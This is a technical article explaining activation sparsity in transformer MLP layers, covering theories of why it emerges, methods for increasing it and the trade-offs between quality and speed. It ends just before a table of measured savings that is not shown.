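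Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that this noise reduces the output's sensitivity to the weights wherever the network does not need that sensitivity to fit the data. Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which neuron j has input weights w_j and output weight a_j. The sensitivities of the output h to these weights are

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_j}=\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial w_j}=\begin{cases}a_j\,x & \text{if } w_j\cdot x>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

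Both are zero when the neuron is silent. If noise does shrink them, each neuron should end up firing on as few training examples as it can while the network still works. Unlike the theorem about the first update, this explanation can apply for as long as the noise remains large.

The mathematical support for this effect comes from diagonal linear networks, a toy model with no activation function in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. The effect is a conjecture for ReLU networks, although Andriushchenko and colleagues report supporting experiments on increasingly complex networks. Li and colleagues also found that larger learning rates produced sparser activations in their one-hidden-layer networks.

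The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects sparsity. In the ResNets that Li and colleagues trained, Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, left fewer neurons active than SGD in some layers and about the same number in others. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports that RMSprop, a related optimizer, was unstable in small transformers and left a higher proportion of dead neurons. Neither result isolates the effect of noise, but both are further evidence that sparsity depends on how a network is trained as well as on what it learns.

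The noise theory has two problems as an explanation of sparsity in language models. First, it assumes a network with many more parameters than training examples, which can fit the data perfectly, but T5-Base has 220 million parameters and read about 13 billion tokens in Li and colleagues' standard training run. Second, on unlimited random data the loss can never fall far, so the noise should stay large and make activations very sparse. That happened in the one-hidden-layer networks, but the middle layers of ViT became denser.

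### Flat minima

Noise may also produce sparsity by favouring flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Noisy updates tend to move a network out of sharper minima. A silent ReLU neuron helps make a minimum flat because a small change to its input weights usually leaves it silent and the output unchanged.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, prove that sparsity is one way for a network to resist small disturbances to its weights and hidden values. Since there are other ways, such as shrinking the weights, they also have to argue, partly from measurements of ViT and T5, that training does not achieve the same robustness in those ways. For transformers, the theorem also assumes that training includes random disturbances, such as dropout, which switches off units at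 random.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replace this argument with an exact equation. Consider one token with vector x, and write g_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron i's activation. The gradient on the neuron's input weights is g_i x if the neuron is active and zero if it is silent. Adding up the squared gradients on the input weights of the whole layer, and averaging over the training data, gives

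$$\text{average number of active neurons}=\frac{\text{average total squared gradient}}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2 g_i^2\text{ over active neurons}}$$

For instance, if the total is 12 on average and each active neuron contributes 0.1, then 120 neurons are active on average. Peng and colleagues show that under cross-entropy loss the numerator equals a measure of flatness that is lower for flatter solutions. For transformers, they treat each token as if it had its own copy of the layer's weights.

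The equation holds for any ReLU network, trained or untrained, so it can't explain sparsity by itself. It only shows what has to change when the number of active neurons falls. Peng and colleagues measured both quantities in ViT during training and found that the numerator rose, so the network became less flat by their measure. It became sparser because the denominator rose faster. A bias towards flatness might have kept the numerator from rising even more, but these measurements do not show that flatness caused the sparsity. Late in training on the larger of their two image datasets, the activations became somewhat denser again.

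Experiments that change the training process provide better evidence. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which activations became sparser when models were trained with an optimizer designed to find flat minima, or with noise added to the training examples. In 2026, they used their equation to design three changes to the transformer, which together improved sparsity at inference by at least 36% in relative terms. But one of the changes was a new activation function, so flatness may not explain the whole improvement.

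Peng and colleagues' most informative experiment tests whether training tends towards low activations or towards flat parts of the activation function. With ReLU, either tendency would silence neurons, because the function is flat exactly where its output is zero. They therefore designed activation functions whose flat section has a non-zero output. In one version, the flat section is centred on an input of 1.6 and has an output of 1.6. If training simply made activations smaller, the inputs should gather where the function crosses zero, at about −1.05. Instead, in most layers of a ViT, at least 70% of the inputs ended up on the flat section, despite its non-zero output.

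This is evidence against the idea that training always reduces activations, though it does not contradict Li and colleagues' theorem, which covers only ReLU and only the first update. The network was also far from standard. Its activation functions became steeper with distance from the flat section, and Peng and colleagues added another modification to strengthen the effect. A simpler possible explanation is that a neuron on a flat section receives no gradient from that token, so inputs that arrive there for any reason may tend to stay.

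The theories are compatible. The first updates might push many pre-activations below zero, where ReLU has zero gradient, and noise and the lack of gradient might then keep them there. None of these papers measures how much each process contributes in a large language model.

### The comparison with brains

Li and colleagues compare sparsity in trained transformers with sparsity in brains, where only a small percentage of neurons fire at any one time. They suggest that sparse firing may explain how brains run on so little energy. Neurons use energy after each spike to pump ions back across their membranes, so firing sparingly would have given brains an evolutionary advantage.

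Ordinary training does not penalize neurons for being active. The loss measures only how wrong the predictions are, and a chip doing standard matrix multiplication does the same work whether an activation is zero or not. Researchers can add a penalty, such as an L1 term on the size of the activations. T5 became sparse without one, whereas classical work linking artificial sparsity to the brain relied on explicit penalties, as Li and colleagues note.

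Similar percentages of active neurons in brains and transformers are weak evidence of a shared cause, partly because the percentages measure different things. The figure for a brain depends on how long one watches for a spike, while the figure for a transformer covers a single token. If there is a common cause, resistance to noise is a better candidate than saving energy, because small disturbances to the input of a silent neuron usually have no effect in either system, but the resemblance that Li and colleagues describe does not test this.

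## How is sparsity increased, and what does it cost in quality?

Engineers can make an MLP layer sparser by changing its activation function, penalizing active neurons during training, keeping only the largest activations, or zeroing the small ones after training. Zeroing up to half of a model's activations usually does little harm and needs no retraining. Going beyond 90% generally requires training or retraining with ReLU or a similar function, which lowered the accuracy of Falcon 7B, an older open model, by one to two points. Models of up to 3 billion parameters have worked with over 99% of their neurons at zero, but benchmark scores may not reflect all of the damage at that level.

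### Replacing the activation function

The simplest change is to use ReLU from the start. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with each of four activation functions of the form z·σ(βz), where σ is the sigmoid. Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, 1.7 gives a close approximation to GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. Sparsity rose with β, while accuracy on three benchmarks hardly differed. They accept that SiLU and GELU sometimes score slightly higher, but argue that training the ReLU model slightly longer can close the gap.

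Cetin and colleagues found a similarly small gap in gated models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their SiLU model averaged 47.1% on seven benchmarks and their ReLU model 46.4%. On an average token, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer of the ReLU model were active, so 84% output zero.

Most open models already use SiLU or GELU, and training them again from scratch would be expensive. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore converted trained models by replacing the activation function in the MLP layers with ReLU, then training for 30 billion more tokens to recover the lost accuracy. In a more extensive conversion, with 50 billion tokens of training, they also inserted ReLUs after the normalization steps, so that the inputs to the attention and MLP layers contained zeros too.

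| Model | Neurons at zero | MLP inputs at zero | Attention inputs at zero | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original (GELU) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU in MLP layers | 94% | 0% | 0% | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU after normalization too | 95% | 56% | 56% | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original (SiLU) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, ReLU in MLP layers | 62% | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |
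| Llama 7B, ReLU after normalization too | 65% | 67% | 51% | 66.4% |

The averages cover nine tasks, and the losses varied across them. When Falcon's MLP layers used ReLU, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 74.5% to 69.2%, but it answered trivia questions as well as before. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that some of the loss may come from the extra training and not from ReLU.

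#### Why a ReLU gate can leave many neurons active

Llama ended up much less sparse than Falcon. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that the distribution of inputs to the activation function barely changed during the short retraining, so a converted model's sparsity depends mainly on how many of those inputs were negative beforehand. Nearly all of them were negative in Falcon, while a considerable share were positive in Llama.

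Gating may explain the difference. Falcon has an ordinary MLP, in which a neuron's output is near zero only if its activation function returns a value near zero. Llama has a gated MLP, in which the output is also near zero if the up projection is, so training may do less to make the gate's input negative. Putting ReLU on the gate cannot zero a neuron whose output was small only because of its up projection. This seems to matter less when a model is trained with a ReLU gate from the start, since Cetin and colleagues' model reached 84% sparsity.

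Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to make Llama sparser by raising the cut-off from 0 to 1, using max(0, z − 1). This initially silenced about 95% of neurons. During retraining, accuracy recovered to about the level of the ordinary ReLU version, but sparsity fell quickly, apparently because some inputs moved back above the new cut-off. The fall in sparsity appears in a corrected figure, published after they found an error in their sparsity calculations.

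Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead changed the up projection as well. Their activation function, dReLU, which they used in models called TurboSparse, applies ReLU to both projections:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

A neuron is now active only if both projections are positive. If the gate is positive for 38% of neurons, as in the converted Llama, and the up projection is positive for half of those, then 19% of neurons are active and the layer is 81% sparse instead of 62%. But a neuron can no longer subtract its output vector, because its value is never negative.

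The evidence on whether dReLU reduces quality is mixed. *dReLU Activation Function*, an online copy of part of the TurboSparse paper, claims that dReLU reaches 90% sparsity and performs as well as SwiGLU. In the comparison it describes, the SwiGLU model had lower training loss, but the dReLU model had lower perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text.

In *Q-Sparse*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) got worse results when they converted Mistral 7B, a gated model, with 40 billion tokens of further training. An unmodified copy given the same training averaged 64.6% on five benchmarks. The dReLU version averaged 61.0%, with 85.5% of its neuron values at zero, and the version made with Mirzadeh and colleagues' method averaged 60.8%, with 79.3% at zero.

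Mistral's scores may have fallen further than the older Llama's because they were higher to begin with. The largest drop with dReLU was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, where the score fell from 59.8% to 54.0%. Llama 7B started at only about 35% on MMLU, and guessing gives 25%. Wang and colleagues were also testing alternatives to their own method, and their conversions may not show those alternatives at their best. The ReLUs they inserted after normalization set only about 10% of MLP inputs to zero, compared with 67% in Mirzadeh and colleagues' Llama.

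#### Squared ReLU

Squared ReLU outputs zero for the same inputs as ReLU, so it does not make any more neurons inactive by itself. It shrinks small positive values and enlarges large ones, turning 0.1 into 0.01 and 3 into 9. More of the layer's output then comes from its strongest neurons, so removing the weak ones should do less harm. Wang and colleagues increase sparsity this way by applying squared ReLU to the gate and adding a rule that discards small values. Models that use squared ReLU without such a rule can still be highly sparse, as Nemotron-H-8B is.

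### Penalizing active neurons

An activation function determines which inputs produce a zero, but a penalty can change how often those inputs occur. Cetin and colleagues kept ReLU on the gate and added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h^{\,l}_{t,i}\right|$$

Here h is the value of neuron i on token t in layer l, after multiplication by the up projection. The model has L layers of N neurons, and M is the number of tokens in a batch. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

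This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each value. Lowering a value from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the penalty by the same amount as lowering it from 3.2 to 3.1, so the penalty keeps shrinking small values until they reach zero. A penalty on the square of each value would have little effect on small ones.

Cetin and colleagues recommend λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. In the 1.5B model, this reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to 29, leaving 99.5% at zero. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of a ReLU model without the penalty at all four sizes they tested, from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. The larger models were sparser, averaging 24 active neurons per layer in the 2B model and 39 in the 0.5B. The models differ only in their number of layers, so this agrees with earlier evidence that deeper models are sparser.

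#### How much quality the penalty costs

Benchmark accuracy is not a very sensitive test here. On one of the seven benchmarks, which offers five possible answers, every model scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. Cross-entropy, which measures how well a model predicts text, shows the loss in quality more clearly. In the 1.5B model it rose from 2.255 to 2.297, which means perplexity rose by about 4%. Luo and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by only 1% when they measured how many neurons a model could skip. The sparse model's perplexity was about 6% higher than that of the SiLU model, which had a cross-entropy of 2.240.

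The recommended penalty may also be close to the point where accuracy begins to fall. Cetin and colleagues say a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵ causes essentially no drop in task performance, but one of their tables shows accuracy falling from 46.4% to 44.8% at that setting, and slightly more in a version without gating.

Some of the extra sparsity comes from dead neurons. With the recommended penalty, over 30% of neurons did not fire once in a training step of about a million tokens. Cetin and colleagues revived nearly all of them by moving the gate weights of dead neurons a tenth of the way towards fresh random values after each step. The revived model still had 29 active neurons per layer, and its accuracy was 46.6%, slightly above that of the model without a penalty. But its cross-entropy did not improve, so dead neurons were probably not the main reason the sparse model predicted text less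 well.

#### When a penalty works less well

Introducing the penalty later in training makes it much less effective. In another run, Cetin and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty and then increased it gradually over the next 5,000. The model ended with 108 active neurons per layer instead of 29, even though the final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one. Raising the coefficient further made training unstable. A likely reason for the weaker effect is that an early penalty acts on neurons whose output is still mostly noise, whereas a later one has to silence neurons the model already relies on. If so, an L1 penalty will be less effective on a finished model than on a new one.

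A network can also reduce an L1 penalty without setting any activations to zero. Halving every neuron's up projection and doubling its output vector halves the penalty without changing the layer's output. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, discourages this because the output vectors have to grow. The effect of a given L1 coefficient may therefore depend on the weight decay as well as on when the penalty begins.

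With a penalty, the number of active neurons can still vary from token to token. In the 1.5B model, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the average number. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov" activated the fewest neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many more.

### Keeping only the largest activations

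A top-k rule sets the same limit on the number of active neurons for every token. Each layer computes its activations as usual, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. Li and colleagues applied this rule to the MLP layers of T5 and ViT throughout training. It guarantees sparsity on every input from the first training step, whereas emergent sparsity develops gradually and can be low on some tokens.

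Li and colleagues found that a k of 64 was enough for T5 to come close to the ordinary model's quality, and a k of 256 was enough for ViT. For the base-size models, those are 2.1% and 8.3% of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. An ordinary T5-Base activates about 80 neurons per layer on average and an ordinary ViT about 190, so the rule required little more sparsity than the models already had and mainly limited the denser layers and tokens. The 3-billion-parameter T5 is a harder test because its layers have 16,384 neurons. With a k of 128, or 0.8% of them, its accuracy fell by only about 0.3%.

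#### Effects on robustness

The rule had some advantages as well. Li and colleagues trained an image transformer with a k of 128 and compared it with an ordinary one:

| Test | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
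| Accuracy with Gaussian noise in the images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The top-k model's gain with random labels probably comes from memorizing less. With 80% of labels random, the ordinary model's accuracy on new images began to fall after about 45,000 steps, even though its fit to the training labels kept improving, while the top-k model's accuracy on new images rose until the end of training. The comparison doesn't show whether top-k is better than methods designed for noisy labels, and these results don't establish the same benefits for language models.

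#### The cost of selection

Finding the largest activations takes time. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) reports a test on a variant of Google's Gemma 2 9B that uses squared ReLU without gating and keeps about 2% of the 24,576 neurons in each layer. A training pass through one MLP block took 33 milliseconds without selection, 89 with an existing approximate top-k method, and 38 with a faster approximate method. The test measured speed but not accuracy.

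*Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) keeps at most two of every four neighbouring activations, a pattern that GPUs can exploit more easily than scattered zeros. It reports minimal loss of quality in models with squared ReLU, using an emulated version of the method. This is plausible because the rule would rarely remove anything from a very sparse layer. If each neuron independently had a 10% chance of being active, only about 0.4% of groups of four would have more than two active.

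### Making the input to every linear layer sparse

Silent neurons save computation mainly in the down projection, which Mirzadeh and colleagues put at roughly 30% of the total. Wang and colleagues therefore applied a top-k rule to the input of every linear layer, including those in attention. The rule builds a mask m with a 1 for each of the k entries of the input vector x that are largest in absolute value, and a 0 for the rest. The layer then rescales x ⊙ m, the input with its smaller entries set to zero, and multiplies it by the weights.

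#### The straight-through gradient

A mask makes training harder because the discarded entries receive no gradient. If x̃ = x ⊙ m, the ordinary gradient of the loss ℓ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \tilde{x}}\odot m$$

which is zero wherever the mask is zero. Over many layers, these zeros can shrink the gradient that reaches the early ones. Wang and colleagues instead use a straight-through estimator, which ignores the mask when computing gradients:

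$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\approx\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \tilde{x}}$$

Suppose x is (3, 1, −0.5, 0.2) and k is 2, so the layer receives (3, 1, 0, 0). If the gradient with respect to this masked input is (0.1, −0.2, 0.4, −0.3), the ordinary method passes back (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0), while the straight-through method passes back all four numbers. The straight-through update moves the third entry further below zero, and after enough such updates it could enter the top two by magnitude. The true gradient for that entry is zero, because a tiny change to −0.5 does not affect the output, but the straight-through gradient allows training to bring in an entry that would be useful.

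In a 300-million-parameter model, removing the straight-through gradient and replacing the top-k rule with ReLU each significantly worsened the training loss. With ReLU, sparsity also declined during training, mainly in the inputs to the attention, gate and up projections.

#### How the cost changes with sparsity and size

Wang and colleagues trained models from 300 million to 7 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their loss, with N the number of parameters and S the share of inputs at zero:

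$$\text{loss}(N,S)=E+\frac{A(S)}{N^{\alpha}},\qquad A(S)=B+C\,e^{\beta/(1-S)}$$

E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and the second term is the loss that a larger model can reduce. With the fitted values (α = 0.10, β = 0.05, B = 0.01 and C = 1.89), the second term is about 3% higher than a dense model's at 40% sparsity, 5% higher at 50% and 22% higher at 80%. If the formula holds at 90%, it would be 57% higher.

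Wang and colleagues say that a large enough sparse model can match a dense one, because the gap between them shrinks as N grows. Under the formula, however, the gap falls by only about 27% from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, and the sparse model's reducible loss stays higher than the dense model's by a percentage that does not change with size.

The formula also helps in choosing between a small dense model and a larger sparse one. When an input is zero, the model can skip the weights that would multiply it, so the number of weights in use is about N(1 − S). If this number is fixed, more sparsity allows a larger model but makes each parameter less useful. Wang and colleagues calculate that the best sparsity is about 46%, with 1.84 times as many parameters as the dense model, or about 61% for models that restrict each weight to one of three values.

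They also applied the method to Mistral 7B, using the same further training as in their tests of ReLU and dReLU. With about 60% of neuron values and 40% of other inputs at zero, the model averaged 63.7% on the five benchmarks, 0.9 points below the dense copy. With 80% and 50% at zero, it averaged 61.7%. Both versions scored higher than the ReLU and dReLU conversions while using fewer weights per token, so in this comparison spreading the zeros across the model worked better than concentrating them in the MLP neurons.

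*Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations* (2026), a later study by the same researchers, reports that the quality gap to dense models narrows as models get larger, grows faster than linearly with sparsity, and depends little on the amount of training data. It also found that larger models better tolerate being made sparse after training.

### Zeroing small values without retraining

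Retraining on tens of billions of tokens takes a lot of compute, so some methods increase sparsity without changing the weights. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) describes TEAL, which sets activations of small absolute size to zero throughout the model. The paper reports 40% to 50% sparsity with minimal loss of performance in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

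Like the baseline for critical sparsity, this result relies on the small entries of a vector contributing little. The same approach would reduce quality far more at the sparsity levels that ReLU models reach, since the smallest 90% by magnitude of a long list of normally distributed numbers accounts for about 56% of the sum of squares. TEAL's sparsity figure also covers different parts of the model than the ReLU figures do, because it is an average over the whole network, including the inputs to the attention and MLP layers.

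A cut-off based on size gives less control over sparsity than a top-k rule because the number of values below it can vary from token to token. In *La RoSA*, Liu, Xu and colleagues criticize size-based methods for fluctuating sparsity and unstable speedups. Their method instead rotates each layer's activations before making them sparse. The resulting zeros need not correspond to individual neurons, which would make them less useful for working out what a neuron responds to.

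### Comparing the methods

In the table below, exact zeros come from a function or rule the model was trained with, so skipping them does not change its output. Approximate zeros come from removing small values after training, which changes the output slightly. All the exact results come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The Gemma results are Szatkowski and colleagues' measurements of critical sparsity, which by definition allows a 1% loss. The quality losses are only roughly comparable because the benchmarks differ.

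| Zeros | Model | Method | Sparsity | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 3B parameters** | | | | |
| Exact | ViT | Top-k, k = 128 | 95.8% of neurons | 0.02 points |
| Exact | T5 3B | Top-k, k = 128 | 99.2% of neurons | About 0.3% |
| Exact | Gated models, 0.5B to 2B | ReLU and L1 penalty | Over 99% of neurons | Up to 0.3 points; perplexity 4% higher at 1.5B |
| Approximate | Gemma 3 1B | Top-p cut-off | 50.2% of neurons | 1% |
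| **7B parameters and above** | | | | |
| Exact | Falcon 7B | Conversion to ReLU | 94% of neurons | 1.6 points |
| Exact | Llama 7B | Conversion to ReLU gate | 62% of neurons | 1.3 points |
| Exact | Mistral 7B | Conversion to dReLU | 85.5% of neurons | 3.6 points |
| Exact | Mistral 7B | Top-k on every linear layer | 60% of neurons, about 40% of other inputs | 0.9 points |
| Approximate | Gemma 3 27B | Top-p cut-off | 74.1% of neurons | 1% |
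| Approximate | Llama and Mistral, 7B to 70B | TEAL | 40% to 50% across the model | "Minimal", according to its developers |

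## When do silent neurons save time and energy?

Skipping silent neurons saves the most time when a model writes text for one user at a time. The model normally has to read nearly all its weights from memory for each new token, but it can skip those of silent neurons. In tests by Meta researchers in 2026, MLP layers with 90% of their neurons silent ran between 1.7 and 3.3 times as fast on a GPU. The gains are smaller when a model handles many tokens together, as when it serves many users, reads a long prompt or trains. In that setting, models with over 99% of their neurons silent ran about 20% faster.

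### Why zeros do not automatically save time

GPUs, the chips that run most large models, multiply matrices in rectangular blocks. Their fastest circuits process a whole block at once, so zeros save time only when they fill an entire block, which can then be skipped. If each neuron independently has a 95% chance of being silent on a given token, all the neurons in a group of 64 are silent only about 4% of the time. Software can gather the scattered non-zero values instead, but it then has to track their positions and makes less use of the fast circuits. Cetin and colleagues note that standard sparse routines often run slower than dense ones on modern GPUs, despite doing far less arithmetic.

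Some GPUs can skip zeros directly if at most two of every four neighbouring values are non-zero. This pattern can halve the arithmetic at best, even when over 90% of activations are zero. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) studies ways to use the pattern in MLP layers during training.

When a model generates one token at a time, the bottleneck is reading the weights from memory, because each weight is used for only one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 6 billion parameters takes up 12 GB at 16 bits per weight. The H100 GPUs that Cetin and colleagues used can read about 2 TB per second, so reading the weights takes at least 6 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic takes a small fraction of that. Scattered zeros help here because, for each skipped neuron, the GPU avoids reading whole vectors of weights, each thousands of numbers long.

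### The cost of computing the gate

A gated MLP with ReLU on the gate can skip the up and down projections of silent neurons, but only after computing the gate projection for every neuron. All three projections have the same number of weights, so if a share s of the neurons is silent, the cost relative to a dense layer is

$$\frac{1+(1-s)+(1-s)}{3}=1-\frac{2s}{3}$$

With 95% of neurons silent, the layer needs (1 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 37%, of the dense layer's computation, which makes it 2.7 times as fast. Raising sparsity to 99% reduces the computation only to 34%. Even if every neuron were silent, the gate would require a third of the dense layer's computation, so the speedup can't exceed threefold. In an MLP without a gate, the model has to multiply by the first of two matrices in full, which limits the speedup to twofold.

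The speedup for the whole model is smaller because attention and other operations take as long as before. If the MLP layers account for 80% of the work, 95% sparsity makes the whole model about twice as fast.

### A smaller gate

Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, get past the threefold limit by giving the gate fewer weights. They replace the gate matrix with

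$$W_{\text{gate}}=G+UV$$

V compresses the token's vector, by default to an eighth of its width, and U expands the result into one number per neuron. G is a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row, so it adds one coordinate of the token's vector to each neuron's gate value with almost no computation. Without G, the gate values of thousands of neurons would all be combinations of a few hundred numbers. The models that Lomeli and colleagues trained without G predicted text less well.

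Compressing the gate saves weights, which are used to add neurons. In one example, the layer grows from 7,168 neurons to 9,787 with the same total number of weights. At the default compression, the gate accounts for about 7% of the layer's weights instead of 33%. With 90% of neurons silent, the layer needs about a sixth of the dense layer's arithmetic. The maximum possible reduction in arithmetic rises from threefold to over thirteenfold.

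The table shows how much faster a sparse model with 5.8 billion parameters runs than an ordinary dense model when generating one token at a time. Lomeli and colleagues made the model's neurons sparse partway through training, which raised cross-entropy by 0.65% in the version with the small gate.

| | Full gate, 90% silent | Small gate, 90% silent | Small gate, 95% silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in MLP arithmetic (calculated) | 2.5× | 6.0× | 8.3× |
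| GPU, MLP layers only, 32-bit | 2.06× | 3.31× | 3.90× |
| GPU, MLP layers only, 16-bit | 1.71× | 2.41× | – |
| CPU, whole model, 32-bit | 1.53× | 1.88× | – |

The small gate is faster in every test, but it achieves a smaller share of its theoretical speedup. The GPU timings leave out attention and everything else outside the MLP layers, so users would see a smaller speedup. The 16-bit results are more relevant than the 32-bit ones because models often run at 16 bits.

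Storing the weights in fewer bits also speeds up generation, and it works well with sparsity. At 8 bits per weight, the dense layer ran 2.81 times as fast as at 32 bits. Adding the small gate and 90% sparsity raised this to 8.13 times, a further speedup of about 2.9 times.

The main drawback is that the small gate works best in a model trained with it from the start. Lomeli and colleagues also replaced the full gate with a small one in Qwen3-1.7B, an existing open model, but this removed 294 million parameters. After further training, the model's cross-entropy was 1.937, worse than the 1.875 of an equally sparse version that kept the full gate.

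### Predicting which neurons will fire

A model can avoid computing the full gate by predicting which neurons will be active. *Deja Vu* (2023) places small predictors in front of the attention and MLP layers, and the model reads only the weights they select. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024), a survey of inference methods, reports that this more than doubled speed by reducing the data read from memory.

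*PowerInfer* (2023) applies the idea to home computers, whose GPUs often have too little memory for a large model. It keeps the "hot" neurons, which fire often, in GPU memory and assigns the others to the CPU. In the paper's example, neurons 3, 5 and 7 are hot, and the predictor selects 3, 4 and 5 for the next token. The GPU computes 3 and 5 but skips 7, which was not selected. The CPU computes 4, and the GPU adds up the results.

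The hot neurons can change with the text. *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (2025) describes Hermes, a system that divides neurons between a GPU and memory modules that can do some of the computing, and adjusts the division as it runs. It predicts which neurons will fire from those that fired on neighbouring tokens and from correlations between layers. The predictor takes up less than 1 MB and has a reported accuracy of 98%.

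That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most neurons are silent. Suppose 500 of a layer's 10,000 neurons are active. A predictor that labels every neuron silent is 95% accurate but would remove the layer's entire output. At 98% accuracy, a predictor makes 200 mistakes. If all 200 are silent neurons labeled active, the model computes them unnecessarily and its output does not change. If all 200 are active neurons labeled silent, the layer loses 40% of its active neurons. A designer can miss fewer active neurons by selecting more neurons overall, but this reduces the speedup.

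Lomeli and colleagues point out that these predictors are meant for ReLU models. In a SiLU model, even a perfect predictor would change the output slightly.

Choosing neurons afresh for every token also means the model keeps needing different weights. In *SparseInfer*, Wang, Vahidian and colleagues instead select a set of "core neurons" while the model processes the prompt, then keep that set fixed. They report a 10.33-fold speedup. If the MLP layers account for 80% of the work, removing them entirely would make a model only five times as fast, so the result probably also depends on the hardware or the baseline.

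### Serving many users at once

A server usually generates text for a batch of users together. It reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token, so the time and energy spent reading are shared across the batch. But it has to read a neuron's weights if even one of those tokens activates the neuron.

If every token activates 5% of neurons, and does so independently, the share of neurons that a batch of B tokens needs is

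$$1-0.95^{B}$$

If each token independently activates 5% of neurons, the share activated by at least one token in a batch is 34% for 8 tokens, 81% for 32 and 96% for 64. In a gated MLP, a batch of 32 therefore uses (1 + 0.81 + 0.81)/3, or 87%, of the dense layer's weights, and the speedup falls from 2.7 for a single token to 1.15.

In practice, some neurons fire much more often than others, which makes the problem less severe. Suppose 2.5% of neurons fire on every token and the rest fire on about 2.6% of tokens. The average is still 5% per token, but 32 tokens together need only 58% of the neurons because they share the ones that always fire. Tokens from similar texts may share even more neurons.

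*Deja Vu* found that the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the batch, and took this as a sign that neurons fire unevenly. This is weak evidence, because the same happens when all neurons fire equally often. In the calculation above, 32 times as many tokens need only 16 times as many neurons. A better test would compare the measured share of neurons needed with the share expected if neurons fired equally often and independently.

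*Polar Sparsity* (2025) reports that in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, the early layers stayed sparse even in large batches, because each token activated under 1% of their neurons on average, while the deeper layers became dense. Some of the savings in the early layers probably come from the dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found there, which an engineer could delete without using sparse software.

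Lomeli and colleagues accept that sparsity is mainly useful for generating one token at a time. They suggest that for batched inference, sparsity is better suited to mixture-of-experts models than to dense ones, because the router divides the tokens among the experts and each neuron processes fewer of them.

### Processing thousands of tokens together

When a model trains or reads a long prompt, it handles thousands of tokens at once, so it reuses each weight many times. Arithmetic then takes up much more of the time, and dense multiplication is at its most efficient. Cetin and colleagues designed their software for this setting. It keeps a separate list of active neurons for each token, so a neuron that fires on one token does not have to be computed for the others.

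#### Packing the active neurons

The software has to produce these lists without slowing down the gate projection. Suppose the gate values of eight neurons are

$$(0,\,2,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,3)$$

ELLPACK, an established format for sparse data, would pack the values 2, 1 and 3 into a row and store their positions, 2, 7 and 8. But a GPU divides the eight neurons among groups of threads that work independently, and no group can place its nonzero values in the packed row until the groups before it have counted theirs. The GPU therefore has to wait or make a second pass over the data, and either can take as much time as sparsity saves.

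Cetin and colleagues' format, TwELL, keeps a shorter list for each tile, the set of neurons that one group of threads handles, and records how many values the list holds. With tiles of four neurons, the first list contains the value 2 at position 2, and the second contains 1 and 3 at positions 7 and 8. Because each tile has its own list, each group can pack its results before writing them to memory. A second program reads the lists and computes the up and down projections for the active neurons only. Tokens in the same text tend to activate the same neurons, so the weights this program needs are often already in the GPU's fast cache.

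Training requires a further step because a few tokens activate far more neurons than average, which would overflow their lists. For most of the sparse models, the software stores packed lists for tokens with up to 128 active neurons and puts the remaining tokens in an ordinary dense table. It reuses the packed lists when computing gradients, which saves memory and arithmetic.

#### Measured savings

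The models in this table use ReLU gates and an L1 penalty, and over 99% of their neurons are silent. Each result is relative to a ReLU model of the same size without the penalty, running on ordinary dense software.

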